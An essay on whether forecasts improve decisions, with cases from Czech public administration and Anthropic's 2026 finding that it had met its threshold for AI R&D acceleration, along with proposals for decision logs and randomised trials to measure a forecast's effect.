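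A Czech project tried to avoid irrelevant questions by consulting officials first. *Forecasting in the Czech public administration* describes several meetings with each government partner about its needs and how it would use the predictions. The partners then submitted two to four questions on each topic, and about 100 forecasters discussed them for three weeks. The organisers then helped the officials apply the results. The organisers published their account while the tournament was still running, which was too early to tell whether any decision had changed.

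### Anthropic's threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic openly based a safety decision on a forecast. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its AI systems, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company can meet this threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as the baseline pace would bring in two. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

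On 2 November Anthropic warned investors in a prospectus that it might "imminently meet" this threshold. On 9 November it published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold. The next day it announced that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is compatible with the report because it concerned where the company's research is heading, not a single model.

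A good reason to let expectations count is that waiting for results can delay safeguards. Suppose the pace of AI progress doubles in January, the company needs six months of results to notice, and new safeguards take another three months. By the time they are ready in October, AI has advanced as far as it would have in 18 months at the old pace. If the company had correctly forecast the change by the previous October, it could have had the safeguards ready in January. Anthropic admitted in its 2 November filing that it had in the past recognised a significant acceleration only after it occurred.

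The observed evidence was also too close to the threshold to show clearly whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private version of the company's August risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, which differs from 2 by about 11 days of baseline progress a year. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July. By November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) was reporting METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice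 as fast as the year before.

Anthropic clearly read its own forecasts, but we can't tell how much they changed its belief, because METR published its findings between the two filings and Anthropic also cited its existing rate of progress. The effect on decisions is even less clear. Zinner reports that the company plans to keep records of all critical AI development, use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. But on 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. It is far too early to know whether its decisions will turn out better.

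Outsiders can't judge the forecast itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. The filing also doesn't name the models, the amount of acceleration or the date. Anthropic could fix this by giving METR dated predictions to keep sealed until they were too old to help competitors.

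The word "expect" also doesn't specify how confident the company has to be. If it means a probability above 50%, the company may act too late. If the extra precautions would cost a twentieth of the loss they prevent, the cost-loss rule implies that Anthropic should start on them once the probability of that loss passes 5%.

### How to measure the value of a forecast

In all these cases, we don't know what people would have done without the forecast. An agency could find out with little effort by keeping decision logs. Before an official opens a forecast, she writes down her own probability, what she intends to do, and what probability would change her mind. After reading it, she records her new probability and her decision.

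For example, she might put the chance of a serious AI-assisted biological attack at 1%, plan no new checks on DNA orders, and write that she would introduce them if her estimate rose above 2%. She then reads a forecast of 4%, raises her estimate to 3%, and introduces the checks. The log is good evidence that the forecast changed her belief and her decision. If she had raised her estimate to 3% but not introduced the checks, the agency would know that something other than her estimate kept her from introducing them. The Cultivate Labs founder wants leaders to go further and agree in advance how a forecast will change a decision.

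A log can't show that the new decision was better. It also can't separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of keeping the log, since writing down a probability may make an official think harder. An agency could separate the two by having every official keep a log but giving the forecast to a randomly chosen half. Officials who work together would have to be in the same group, or they would share the forecast.

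Such a trial needs many decisions. Suppose half of all decisions turn out well without forecasts, and 55% do with them. The agency would need about 1,560 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If forecasts raised the share to 70%, about 90 in each group would be enough. No government makes thousands of decisions about AI catastrophe, so a trial would have to use smaller and more frequent ones, such as which AI systems to inspect first or which research to fund. The charitable EA Animal Welfare Fund already forecasts the outcomes of its grants. A funder of AI research could do the same and randomly vary which forecasts its staff see. A good result would not prove that forecasts also improve decisions about extinction, but a bad one would be a reason to doubt that they do.

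In a trial, officials who don't receive a forecast should still receive other advice, as they normally would. Rosenberg thinks forecasting research should be compared with the work of think tanks, though he has been disappointed by most attempts to measure their influence too. One group could get a forecast and another a think-tank briefing that cost as much to produce. A third could get only a line drawn through past data, a method that did at least as well as the XPT's participants. A trial could also test the Swift Centre director's theory. If officials who wrote down and compared their own probabilities made decisions as good as those of officials who received a panel's forecast, most of the benefit would come from exposing disagreement, and governments could get it without paying for a panel.

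Confidentiality makes this work harder but doesn't rule it out. METR read Anthropic's private evidence, published its conclusions and described what the company had made it leave out. An outside reviewer could do the same with the Forecasting Research Institute's case studies and publish how many include a plan the decision-maker recorded before seeing the forecast. The researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform has offered to tell an outside observer privately about cases she knows of. She knew of no randomised trials that had measured the impact of forecasts in this way, but wrote that she was working on one.
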